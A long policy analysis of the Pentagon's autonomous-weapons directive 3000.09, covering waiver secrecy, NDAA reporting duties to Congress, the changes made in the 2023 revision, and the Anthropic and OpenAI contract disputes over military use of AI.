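A delayed total is hard to object to on any of the three grounds. If the number is small enough to identify a particular weapon, the Pentagon could publish a range, such as "fewer than five", or wait until there are more. The 2019 statement is modest evidence that publishing a total would do no harm, since a spokesperson was free to give one, although that total was zero and could not have exposed a weapon.

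Secrecy about waivers is harder to justify, because they are the decisions outsiders would most like to know about. But promptly publishing even the number of waivers could warn an enemy that something is coming. Publishing it three years later would help the enemy much less and still be quite useful to the public.

### Reasons other than security

The record does not rule out more mundane explanations. A press office can easily apply a blanket refusal without having to judge which answers are safe. Officials may also want to avoid the headlines that would follow the first confirmed approval, or the questions it would raise at the UN talks. Poor classification practices could also contribute. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reported in October on a Pentagon memo that blamed outdated classification and declassification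 procedures for "dysfunction" that endangered the department's mission. The memo is about how the department handles information in general, so it is not evidence that anyone misclassified a weapons review.

The classification rules help narrow this down because they require an identifiable harm to national security. If the count of reviews is classified, as the August 2023 remark might suggest, officials should be able to explain in general terms how releasing it would cause such harm, without mentioning any weapon. If the count is not classified, the Pentagon is choosing to withhold it and could release it at any time.

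## What Congress is told that the public is not

Congress has used three successive NDAAs, the yearly defense policy laws, to obtain some of the information the Pentagon will not give reporters. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe each provision as building on the last. All three direct the information to the congressional defense committees (the armed services and appropriations committees of the House and Senate).

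### A briefing after the rule changes

Section 251 of the FY2024 NDAA requires the Secretary of Defense to brief the committees "not later than 30 days after making a modification" to the directive, explaining what changed and why, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*FY2024 NDAA, Section 251*, 2023). Congress passed the requirement at the end of 2023, the year the Pentagon rewrote the directive.

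The section requires a briefing, not a written report, and does not mention classification. Officials can therefore meet the requirement in private and leave no document that a committee could later publish. If the Pentagon releases the revised directive, anyone can compare the old and new wording, so the committees mainly gain an explanation of the changes.

The committees are also briefed on changes to the directive only after they are made. In June 2026, a week after President Trump ordered a new version, Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that sped up fielding or compressed testing. Section 251 did not entitle him to an answer before the revision was made. In May, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had told senators he expected the policy to "change more frequently than it has in the past", according to Army Times' *Pentagon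 policy isn't keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026). If it does, the committees should get more briefings.

Section 251 names only Directive 3000.09, whereas the two later laws also cover "any successor" to it. If the Pentagon moved its rules into a document with another number, its lawyers could argue that later changes to that document required no briefing.

### A yearly list of weapons

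Section 1066 of the FY2025 NDAA goes further because it concerns particular weapons. By 31 December 2025, and yearly until the end of 2029, the Secretary must send the committees "a comprehensive report on the approval and deployment" of lethal autonomous weapons. According to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, each report must list the weapons that:

- senior officials have approved for use under the directive, with the dates
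- have received a waiver of senior review, with the dates
- are undergoing review
- officials did not approve during review

The largest gap in the lists concerns exemptions. If a program office decides that its munition is semi-autonomous, the munition never enters senior review and appears on none of the four lists. This law also does not require the Pentagon to send Congress the internal record that explains the exemption. The committees would therefore not learn about weapons that the Pentagon may have wrongly exempted.

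The wording also leaves some doubt about how to list weapons that are between the two approvals. A munition with permission to enter formal development does not yet have approval "for use", and its second review may be years away. The Pentagon could reasonably list it as under review or not list it at all. Although the report is supposed to cover deployment, none of the four items requires the Pentagon to say where the military has deployed anything.

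The first report covers "all relevant time periods, as determined by the Secretary", which could reach back to November 2012 or only to January 2023. The shorter period would leave out any approvals under the older directive, and later reports would omit them too, because each covers only the time since the previous one.

### Notice of each waiver

Section 1061 of the FY2026 NDAA requires the Pentagon to notify Congress in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver, because waivers are for urgent military needs and a yearly report would be a slow way to learn of them. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, the notice must contain "the rationale for the waiver", a description of the weapon or technology, and the waiver's "anticipated duration". The requirement is codified at 10 U.S.C. 130g and, unlike the yearly reports, has no end date.

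If the Deputy Secretary waived review for a munition on 1 March, the Army could send it into combat on 2 March, and a notice that reached the committees on 31 March would still be on time. That is soon enough for members to question a long campaign, but possibly too late for a short one.

Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon need not tell Congress when it extends a waiver beyond the expected period, and that waivers from earlier years may no longer appear in the yearly reports. If the Deputy Secretary granted the munition a six-month waiver and then kept extending it, the committees might have only the original notice. Basumallik and colleagues recommend updating Congress on extensions and on waivers with no end date.

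Section 1061 also added legal reviews to three of the four yearly lists, leaving the list of approvals unchanged. The list of waivers now includes weapons whose legal review was waived, the list of pending weapons includes those still under legal review, and the list of refusals includes those that failed it. This gives the committees a better view of refusals in particular, since a weapon that failed legal review might never have reached the three senior officials.

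Congress asks for more information about cyber weapons than about autonomous weapons. The U.S. Code's *§396 Notification Requirements for Cyber Weapons* (2026) requires the military to send Congress its legal reviews of cyber weapons every quarter and to notify it within 48 hours after a military department uses an approved one. None of the three laws on autonomous weapons requires notice of a weapon's use.

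### How an unclassified report can stay unpublished

Section 1066 requires each report to be "in unclassified form" but allows "a classified annex". Section 1061 has nearly the same clause for waiver notices, with an annex "as the Secretary determines necessary". DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024) presented the unclassified form as notable for public transparency. It could be, depending on how much the Pentagon leaves out of the annex. Neither law sets a minimum for the unclassified part, so the Pentagon could put every weapon's name in the annex and leave only general remarks outside it. A committee could complain that this is hardly a comprehensive list in unclassified form, but the Pentagon makes the initial decision about what is classified.

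As a result, the committees receive some unclassified material that the public may never see. Officials can restrict a document without classifying it, for instance by marking it "controlled unclassified information". When the yearly report of the Pentagon's operational test office is classified or controlled, the law requires that Congress also get a version that is "unclassified and does not require safeguarding or dissemination controls" (letter published by Senator Warren's office, 2026). Section 1066 contains no such requirement.

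Another statute, section 122a of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, requires the Pentagon to post its reports to Congress online "to the maximum extent practicable". The duty does not apply to a report that contains classified information, information exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, or anything the Secretary decides to withhold in the interest of national security. If an annex counts as part of the report, one classified line in it would remove the duty to post the unclassified pages too.

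The government also has a public website for reports that agencies must send to Congress. Agencies don't have to use it for reports that go to the armed services or appropriations committees, which are the recipients in this case, according to Federal News Network and *44 U.S.C. Chapter 39*. Even for reports that the website does cover, *Title 44* makes the head of each agency responsible for deciding what to withhold.

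The Pentagon can still publish the unclassified part voluntarily. In March 2022, Biden sent Congress a yearly report on the legal basis for US military operations with a classified annex, and the White House put the unclassified report online (Biden 2022, *Letter to Certain Congressional Committees on the Annual Report*). By contrast, the Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG 2026) lists a February evaluation of how an intelligence agency integrated Maven, but notes that the report contains classified information and that no redacted version is available.

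### If only the counts were unclassified

As a plausible compromise, the Pentagon could put the number of weapons on each list in the unclassified part and their names and dates in the annex. The figures in this table are invented.

| List | Count | What a reader could conclude | What the reader still would not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved for use | 2 | Senior officials have reviewed and approved lethal autonomous weapons | Whether the weapons attack ships, tanks or people, and where units may use them |
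| Waived | 1 | The Deputy Secretary has set senior review aside once | Which threat was urgent, and whether the waiver is still in force |
| Under review | 3 | More weapons may follow | How close any of them is to fielding |
| Not approved | 0 | Officials refused nothing in this period | Whether program offices withdrew weak proposals first |

Even these few numbers would show whether the review process has ever produced a decision, which has been uncertain since 2019. They would reveal much less about how strict the process is. Two approvals and no refusals might mean that the officials approve whatever they receive, or that the working group warns program offices about problems early, so that only sound proposals reach the officials. To tell the difference, a reader would need to know what the officials asked for and what the services changed in response.

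Counts would become more informative over several years. Suppose the next report showed four approvals, one refusal and nothing under review. At most three of those five decisions could concern weapons that were pending a year earlier, so at least two weapons must have entered and finished review between reports. That would suggest a fairly fast process, and Congress would never have seen those two on the list of pending weapons.

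The main omission would be the number of other weapons the services had exempted that year. Two approvals would be a small part of the year's decisions if the services had exempted 40 other weapons, but nearly all of them if they had exempted none. The committees would have the names in the annex, but they would not have this number either.

### The record so far

The first Section 1066 report was due on 31 December 2025 and the second is due on 31 December 2026. Web and news searches on 6 December 2026 found no waiver notice and no sign that the Pentagon had delivered or published a report, that any member of Congress had described one, or that anyone had requested one under the Freedom of Information Act. The searches did not cover the Congressional Record's lists of what Congress receives, which could record a delivery. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service described the reporting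 duty without mentioning that a report had arrived.

There may be no public waiver notice because there have been no waivers since the law took effect. The lack of a public yearly report is harder to interpret, because the law requires one even when there is nothing to list. The Pentagon may have delivered the report on time but not posted it online, or the report may be late or not exist.

Complaints from members of Congress give some reason to take the last two possibilities seriously. In the August 2026 letter that Senator Warren's office published, members of both armed services committees complained that the Pentagon had not provided an analysis, required by Congress, of its cuts to the test office. In May, Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, accused the department of refusing to follow the law on briefing members about military operations,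 according to Raw Story's *Dem blasts Pentagon during Hegseth hearing* (2026). Both complaints come largely or wholly from the administration's opponents, and neither is about autonomous weapons.

Outsiders should be able to check whether the report was delivered without seeing it. Section 122a requires the Pentagon to publish a summary of the reports it has sent to Congress under statute by 1 January and 1 July each year, with the title, delivery date and section of law for each. A search on 6 December did not find these summaries. At least one part of the department, the Military Health System, keeps a public list of this kind. Its *Reports to Congress* includes a report dated 23 February 2026 that was made under another section of the same FY2025 law.

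Anyone can also request the report from the Pentagon under the Freedom of Information Act, which generally requires agencies to release the parts that no exemption covers, but the process can be slow. In September 2024 a federal judge found that the Pentagon had not adequately explained why it was withholding 5,000 pages from a journalist who had asked about its use of AI, according to Mealey's *DOD Must Explain FOIA Exemption In AI Usage Case, Judge Says* (2024). The judge did not order the pages released, and denied both sides' motions but allowed them to file again.

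### Whether Congress can check on the public's behalf

The case for this arrangement is that legislators can read what would be dangerous to publish. A committee member who sees a munition's name in the annex can ask in closed session how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank, without revealing anything to an enemy. Members can also act on the answer, while a journalist with the same information could only write about it. *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report, lists among Congress's options restricting funds for the development or use of autonomous weapons and writing the directive's requirements into law.

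Congress learns of changes to the directive, waivers and approvals after officials have made them, but it receives the list of weapons under review while decisions on them are still pending. If a munition is on that list in December and officials are not due to decide until summer, the committees have half a year to ask questions or withhold money. The list gives no such notice of weapons that enter and finish review between two reports, or that skip review under a waiver.

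A more serious weakness is that Congress depends on the Pentagon's own account. The Pentagon compiles the lists, and Section 1066 doesn't require test results, the officials' reasons or outside confirmation. Two proposals from 2026 would require more. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (Omar, 2026) would add an assessment of human command responsibility. According to NOTUS, the Senate's defense bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents and share details of its safety testing.

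Congress has its own audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which in October 2026 published a survey of officials working on ten military AI projects, some of them weapons. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). A list of approved weapons would not contain this information. But the findings are based on officials' answers, and the ten projects are a small sample of the more than 300 that use AI.

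The best source for checking the Pentagon's claims about a particular weapon would be its operational test office, but that office has shrunk. The August letter cites GAO findings that a 2025 reorganization cut the office's authorized civilian positions from 126 to 30, and that the number of programs it oversees fell from 265 to 173. In February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of the roughly 110 programs on one of the Pentagon's faster acquisition routes. GAO warned that the cuts raise the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls", which a senator could not find even with a security clearance.

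According to the same letter, the Pentagon had removed all of the test office's unclassified annual reports from the office's website by 31 July 2026. The signatories asked for the reports to be restored, and for an explanation by 26 August. The removal is a discouraging precedent for Section 1066, because that section is less strict about providing an unrestricted version than the law behind the test reports.

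Members who read an annex also cannot tell the public what is in it. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in debate, but their own chamber can punish them for revealing secrets. If a senator read that the Pentagon had waived review for a munition that searches for and attacks people near towns, she could press officials in private and try to cut the funding. But she couldn't tell voters why, and she might have trouble telling colleagues outside the four committees. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which would consider any treaty on autonomous weapons, does not receive the annexes.

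The annex's secrecy does not explain why nobody appears to have talked about the report itself. Without naming any weapon, a member of Congress could say whether the report had arrived, when it came and how long its unclassified part was. The Pentagon is supposed to publish the delivery date anyway. Until a member or the Pentagon confirms delivery, people outside Congress cannot tell whether the committees are checking the Pentagon's decisions or still waiting for the list.

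## What outsiders have been able to do with the published text

People without security clearances cannot see which weapons have been through senior review, but since January 2023 they have been able to compare two full versions of the rules. The 2012 text is still online, including in a web archive at the University of North Texas. Campaigners have reviewed the differences, a senator has used the 2023 text to question the Defense Secretary, and AI companies have argued with the Pentagon over how much it matters in a contract.

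### The 2012 and 2023 texts side by side

| Subject | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Approving officials | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and technology, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, at both stages | The policy under secretary and the Vice Chairman at both stages, with the research under secretary before formal development and the acquisition under secretary before fielding |
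| Exemptions from senior review | Three | Four, including a new one for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Limit on supervised defensive weapons | They may not select people as targets | They may engage only "materiel" targets |
| The person in charge | "Human operator" | "Operator" |
| Lost contact with an uncrewed platform | A semi-autonomous weapon on board must not pick new targets | No separate rule |
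| AI | No mention | Five ethical principles and a responsible AI strategy |
| Modified weapons | New tests | New tests, and a new senior review if the weapon differs substantially from the approved one |
| Waiver | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception in the waiver clause |

Dropping the word "human" matters least, because the Department of Defense had already defined an operator as a person in 2012. The department also dropped "manned" and "unmanned", a change an official called "purposeful and deliberate", according to Human Rights Watch.

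The rule about lost contact is a more substantial omission. Suppose the operator of an armed drone marks one tank and the enemy then jams the link. Under the 2012 rule, the drone could finish that attack but not go on to attack a second tank. Under the 2023 text, if the Army plans for the drone to choose targets after losing contact, the drone has an autonomous mode and needs senior review unless an exemption applies. But a drone's software might also choose targets after the link fails when nobody intended it to. The 2012 directive covered that case with a specific design rule, while the 2023 directive relies on the general duties to test weapons and minimize failures.

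Comparing only the waiver clauses makes the 2023 directive look much looser on legal reviews than it is. Its waiver clause no longer protects them, but another paragraph, which the clause does not mention, still makes the military services responsible for a legal review of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they acquire or modify. On this reading, the Deputy Secretary can excuse the senior officials from verifying that the legal review is complete, but can't excuse the service from conducting it. Congress may read the directive differently, since its FY2026 law asks for a list of weapons whose legal review the Pentagon has waived.

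The largest addition concerns AI. The 2023 directive incorporates five principles that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020:

- *Responsible*: personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI.
- *Equitable*: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- *Traceable*: relevant personnel understand the technology and can audit its data sources and design.
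- *Reliable*: the AI has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests it within them throughout its life.
- *Governable*: people can disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behavior.

The last of these could be demanding, depending on what "deactivate" means. A missile that uses computer vision and that nobody can recall after launch seems to violate the requirement if the word means stopping a weapon already in flight, but not if it means withdrawing a faulty type of missile from service. The directive does not settle this, and an outsider would have to know how officials treated an actual missile to learn which reading the Pentagon uses.

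The rules for modified weapons became clearly stricter between 2012 and 2023, at least on paper. The 2012 directive required engineers to test changes made to a weapon after its first operational tests, and to check that new software had not broken safety features that worked before. It also barred commanders from modifying a weapon to operate outside the exemptions without approval. The 2023 text adds a standard, absent in 2012, for deciding when an approved weapon has changed so much that the senior officials should review it again.

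The department also changed its definition of target selection, from the "determination" that forces would engage a target in the 2012 version to the "identification" of a target for engagement in the 2023 version. A determination sounds like a decision, whereas image-recognition software routinely identifies things. The new wording slightly supports the view that targeting software selects targets, although the directive still allows semi-autonomous weapons to identify *potential* targets for an operator.

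### How two groups of critics judged the revision

Human Rights Watch concluded that the revision did not radically change the 2012 policy and so missed a chance to repair it. It welcomed the new limit on the area of an engagement. It criticized the revision for keeping the waiver, for still having no policy on law enforcement and border control, and for still providing for sales abroad, after which the United States would lose exclusive control of the weapons.

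Human Rights Watch also objected to a change in the definition of an unintended engagement. The 2012 definition covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators had not meant to target, and the 2023 version changed this to force "against" them. Human Rights Watch worried that the new wording would cover a weapon that targeted a civilian but not one that harmed civilians by damaging infrastructure. The official who briefed civil society groups replied that the department had wanted to broaden the term.

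Suppose a munition hits the right radar and the blast also cuts a village's water main. Both versions of the directive expressly define an unintended engagement to include collateral damage beyond what the law of war allows, so the strike would qualify under either if the damage were excessive. They differ only over damage that is lawful and acceptable to commanders, which the 2012 wording arguably covered. Human Rights Watch is right about the wording, but the change probably has little practical effect.

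Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association, was more suspicious of the Pentagon's purpose. By 2023, Google's workers had revolted against the company's military AI research, some governments had pushed for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and people inside and outside the military doubted AI's reliability. Klare argued that the Pentagon adopted its ethical principles to overcome these concerns, then revised the directive to speed up autonomous weapons programs. As evidence, he cited the phrase "sufficient confidence", which appears six times in the new text and never in the old one.

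Anyone can check that count, and it is correct. But four of the six uses are in passages about monitoring, which require officials to notice when a change in a weapon or its surroundings calls for *more* testing. The stated aim of the section on testing is also still to "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated. The six uses are therefore weaker evidence of a fast track than they first appear.

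Readers can also use the published text to catch critics' mistakes. Human Rights Watch describes the exempt defensive weapons as semi-autonomous, but the directive classes them as operator-supervised autonomous weapons, so the exemption is broader than Human Rights Watch implies. Klare writes that the new working group oversees the review process and ensures compliance, but under the directive it only supports and advises.

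Neither critic could test the revision against a weapon that had been reviewed under it. The two texts would read the same whether the exemption for uncrewed vessels had freed no boats from senior review, or one, or twenty. Human Rights Watch's first recommendation was to make the reviews transparent.

### Senator Gallego's six questions

Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth on 12 June, a week after President Trump had ordered a new version of the directive, and asked for answers to six numbered questions by 26 June. Gallego credits the 2023 directive with procedures to ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within a limited area, allow for termination and resist manipulation. The last column of the table is an estimate of what officials could say in public.

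| What Gallego asked | Closest requirement in the 2023 directive | Could officials answer without naming a weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| How will the new version prevent friendly fire by these weapons or by AI targeting recommendations? | Minimize unintended engagements (for weapons only) | Yes |
| Has the Pentagon assessed whether adversaries want to use incidents to undermine US access to allies' territory, and can it share the assessment? | None | Yes, but the assessment itself may be secret |
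| How does it balance speed against manipulation designed to cause friendly fire or civilian harm? | Anti-tamper mechanisms, cybersecurity and tests against countermeasures | In general terms |
| What protects civilians in host nations? | Limits on time and area, and an account of risks to non-targets | In general terms |
| Has it briefed allies on the fielding of autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory, and how often? | None | Yes |
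| Who works on preventing civilian harm, and does the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group have its own staff for it? | None | Yes |

Three of Gallego's questions build on requirements in the directive. Because the public text requires weapons to be tested against enemy interference, he could ask what a faster process would do to those tests without first asking whether the Pentagon does them. The other three are about alliances, intelligence and staff, which the directive hardly covers.

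No reply from Hegseth appears to be public. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, which first reported the letter, called the department "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive.

Gallego did not ask how many weapons had been through senior review or received a waiver, so even full answers would not have filled the main gap in public knowledge. His question about allies came closest. If Hegseth had replied that allies receive regular briefings, he would have confirmed that the United States fields autonomous weapons on or across their territory. But that could be true even if the only such weapon were a Phalanx gun on a destroyer in a foreign port.

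### The directive as a draft for legislation

Legislators have also drawn on the published text. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the FY2027 NDAA on 10 June 2026. According to Liang, the draft would write the directive's review process into law and spell out its standard of human judgment. Most of that language came from a bill that two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, had introduced two days earlier, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

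The draft would require a weapon to let operators supervise it, include ways to intervene or end an attack, have a fail-safe for manual control, send its controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of its target selection data and logic. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. If a weapon mistook a bus for a tank and struck it, investigators could use the weapon's records to find out why. The directive requires that relevant personnel be able to audit a weapon's technologies and data sources, but it does not expressly require a record of each target choice.

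The draft may be stricter than intended. The directive accepts a munition that flies beyond radio range and ends its attack when its time runs out. Such a munition could satisfy a rule about termination, but it is hard to see how anyone could take manual control of it. The drafters might intend the manual-control requirement to apply only where contact is possible, or they might intend to prohibit the munition. To count the existing weapons that would fail the new test, a member of the public would have to start from the list that the Pentagon withholds.

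### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the directive became part of a dispute over AI contracts. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four AI companies, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It later asked them to allow use of their models for "all lawful purposes". According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its usage policies but refused to allow the use of its model, Claude, for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons.

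Anthropic's chief executive argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that the necessary guardrails "don't exist today". He did not base this argument on the directive. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He also said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability research and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

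Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CBS News that the Pentagon had offered to acknowledge in writing its long-standing policies on autonomous weapons (*Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*). He said it would not give a company a written promise to forgo a use of AI, because it had to prepare for what China might do. "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing," he said. He also objected to putting the military's rules "in the hands of one private company". Anthropic replied that the new language came with legal wording that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will. A person familiar with the talks told CBS News that the company saw the additions as loopholes.

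Readers can check one of Michael's claims against the published directive. According to CBS News, he said law and Pentagon policy already barred using AI to make final targeting decisions without human involvement. The directive supports him if he meant that people must authorize the use of force and officials must first approve most autonomous weapons, but not if he meant that a person must approve each target, because it allows weapons that choose their own targets. Anthropic wanted to exclude those weapons, so acknowledging the policy would not have given it what it asked for.

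The chief Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, went further and wrote that the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Taken literally, this cannot be right, because the Navy has deployed the Phalanx for decades. Parnell probably meant something narrower, such as weapons without any human involvement, but the directive has no such category.

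The two sides did not agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued on 9 March. A district court granted it a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but an appeals court refused its request for a stay on 8 April. The Congressional Research Service describes that refusal as undoing the injunction. According to SecurityWeek, Michael said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, but Anthropic disputes parts of his account.

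The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to have put Claude or any comparable model into an autonomous weapon. Anthropic therefore could not name a program that its exclusion would have kept safe. Michael, arguing against the exclusion, did not name one it would have blocked. He also asked for trust in policies whose results the department does not publish. An example of a weapon that officials had refused to approve would have been good evidence for his side.

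### OpenAI's dated reference

OpenAI announced its own deal a day after the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main contract language, which allows the department to use OpenAI's system for all lawful purposes. Two sentences then deal with weapons.

Under the first, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". The directive avoids that phrase and instead uses a standard of human *judgment*. It comes closest to requiring control in its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, in which an operator keeps control over the choice of targets, but the definition does not oblige anyone to keep a weapon in that category. A lawyer for the Pentagon could argue that Directive 3000.09 never "requires human control" and that this part of the sentence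 therefore restricts nothing unless some other rule requires such control.

The second sentence cites the directive by number and date (25 January 2023) for the requirement that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems undergo rigorous testing before deployment. OpenAI says that because the contract refers to the policies "as they exist today", use of its models must follow today's versions even if the Pentagon later changes them.

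Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, conclude that the contract language OpenAI published does not freeze the law. They read the sentence about testing as a statement of fact about current policy, not a promise. They also argue that "lawful" in a contract means lawful when the parties act, not when they sign. In 1911, the Supreme Court held that a couple could not enforce a railroad's promise of free passes for life because Congress had since banned free passes. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), which concerned savings banks, a clause about obeying applicable laws included laws that Congress passed later. Parties who want to fix the law at one date can write an explicit "freezing clause", but OpenAI published none.

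Several lawyers they quote took a similar view. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said the only real restriction beyond the law was department policy, and that the department "can, of course, change its own policies whenever it wants". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed with Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who had called the terms that follow "all lawful use" window dressing.

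This criticism is strong for the first sentence, which refers to "Department policy" without a date, but less conclusive for the second. The court cases concern acts of Congress, and the Pentagon would not restrict Congress by promising one supplier that it will test to the standard of January 2023. The date must also have some purpose, most likely to identify one version of the policy. But even on the reading most favorable to OpenAI, the second sentence would preserve only the testing requirement, because it does not mention senior review or the standard of human judgment.

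OpenAI relies on more than this wording. It provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety software, keeps cleared employees involved, and can terminate the contract if the Pentagon breaks it. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself, which the deal does not allow. That argument is persuasive for a drone that has to work under jamming, but less persuasive for headquarters software that picks targets and sends them to munitions over a working link, because a cloud model might be enough for that.

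### What a contract gains and loses by citing the directive

A company that cites the directive gets definitions and testing duties that Pentagon staff already know and that its own employees and the public can read. If it writes its own exclusion instead, it has to define the terms itself. Amodei, for example, describes fully autonomous weapons as those that take people "out of the loop entirely". A gun that fires by itself while a sailor stands ready to stop it is autonomous under the directive, but it is debatable whether it is fully autonomous in Amodei's sense.

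A company whose contract requires tests "in accordance with department policy" loses control over what those words will require next year. If a later version of the policy accepted computer simulation in place of flights at a test range, the Pentagon could use the model in a munition that has never flown against decoys and still comply with the contract. If the contract instead attached the 2023 text as an annex and stated that later changes did not affect it, the Pentagon would need the company's consent to lower the standard for that product.

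Michael's objection also applies to the annex, which would give a supplier a veto over how the military uses something it has bought. He had a practical reason to worry, because Claude was then the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks. The objection is weaker when there are several suppliers, because the department can buy from one with looser terms.

Whatever wording the parties choose, the supplier also needs to know whether the customer has followed it. OpenAI's cleared engineers may see some of the customer's conduct, and its software may detect some misuse, but the engineers could not tell the public what they learned about a classified weapon. An ordinary reader can compare the contract with the directive but cannot find out whether any weapon has passed the tests that both documents mention.

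### The directive in international talks

American diplomats have used the policy to argue that the United States already handles autonomous weapons responsibly and that the world needs no new treaty. International talks on these weapons began in 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms, and moved to a formal group of experts in 2017. Because the directive was already public, the US delegation could present it as a finished standard and defend it, as it did in the August 2018 paper on human judgment.

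According to the Congressional Research Service, an earlier paper, from March 2018, argued that automated functions for identifying, tracking, selecting and engaging targets can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. This may well be true of some weapons. The US government could support the claim with test results that compare an autonomous munition with one that a person aims, but it withholds those results for recent weapons.

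The United States has preferred voluntary commitments over new law. Human Rights Watch reports that the 2021 US proposal for a code of conduct won little support. The State Department had more success outside the UN talks with the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it issued on 9 November 2023, about ten months after the revised directive. By 27 November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it. Several of its measures resemble the directive's, including legal reviews, training, testing and a way to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration isn't binding, so its value depends on what each government does at home.

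Supporters and opponents of the American position can both quote the directive accurately in their arguments. Human Rights Watch, an opponent, compared the 2023 directive with the proposals for a treaty and found it out of step with them because it prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. By the group's count, more than 70 countries regarded a treaty with prohibitions and restrictions as necessary, urgent and achievable.

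The US delegation cites the Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot as examples of autonomy that works. These old systems would normally be exempt from senior review when used for defense, so they don't show how the three senior officials would treat a munition that searches for tanks. The United States has not given other governments an example that does.

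## Who can suspend or rewrite the published rule

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior review when a military need is urgent, and either the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary can replace the whole directive. Neither step needs a vote in Congress. In 2026 President Trump ordered a new version, while members of Congress tried to write parts of the existing directive into law.

### The waiver

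Under paragraph 4.2 of the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, any of four officials may ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the requirements for senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The four, who also conduct the reviews, are the under secretaries for policy, acquisition and research, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. A commander who wants a munition quickly can't apply directly and must persuade one of the four to ask, as must the Secretary of the Army.

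Approval requires three officials to agree, but any one of them can request a waiver. Suppose the policy under secretary and the Vice Chairman want to field a munition, but the acquisition under secretary refuses because the crews are poorly trained. Either of the other two can then ask the Deputy Secretary for a waiver, since nothing in paragraph 4.2 prohibits a waiver after a refusal. A single reviewer's objection therefore stops a weapon only if the Deputy Secretary doesn't consider the need urgent.

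The directive's glossary defines "fielding" and "failure" but not "urgent military need". Most people would say that an American base attacked by drones every night urgently needs a defense. But a supervised gun that shoots down the drones is already exempt from senior review, so the Pentagon would need a waiver only for something more aggressive, such as a munition that hunts the drones' crews. An army running out of guided missiles in the middle of a war probably has an urgent need too.

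An urgent military need is harder to judge when there is no fighting. Intelligence analysts might predict that China will have thousands of autonomous boats within two years, and the Navy might want its own boats first. The Deputy Secretary decides whether such a race is an urgent military need, which is a matter of opinion.

The paragraph also sets no time limit. It doesn't confine a weapon that receives a waiver to one unit or one war, or require the officials to complete the review once the emergency is over. Congress has since required notice of each waiver, with the reason and expected duration, but that law doesn't require any waiver to expire.

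### What remains in force during a waiver

The waiver covers only Section 4 of the directive, which contains the review criteria, and paragraph 1.2.c, which requires the approvals.

| Subject | Duty that survives | What the waiver removes |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Designers must allow appropriate levels of it | The senior officials' check that the weapon does so |
| Time and area | The weapon must keep to the intended limits, stop, or consult an operator | Their check of the design |
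| Testing | The services must test rigorously and realistically | Their check of the plans and results |
| Training | The services must certify that operators are trained | Their check that the training is adequate |
| Law | The services must conduct a legal review | Their check that it is complete |
| AI | The Pentagon's ethical principles apply | Their check that the weapon is consistent with them |
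| Risk to non-targets | Only general duties, such as minimizing failures and following the law of war | The one explicit requirement that the targeting logic account for this risk |

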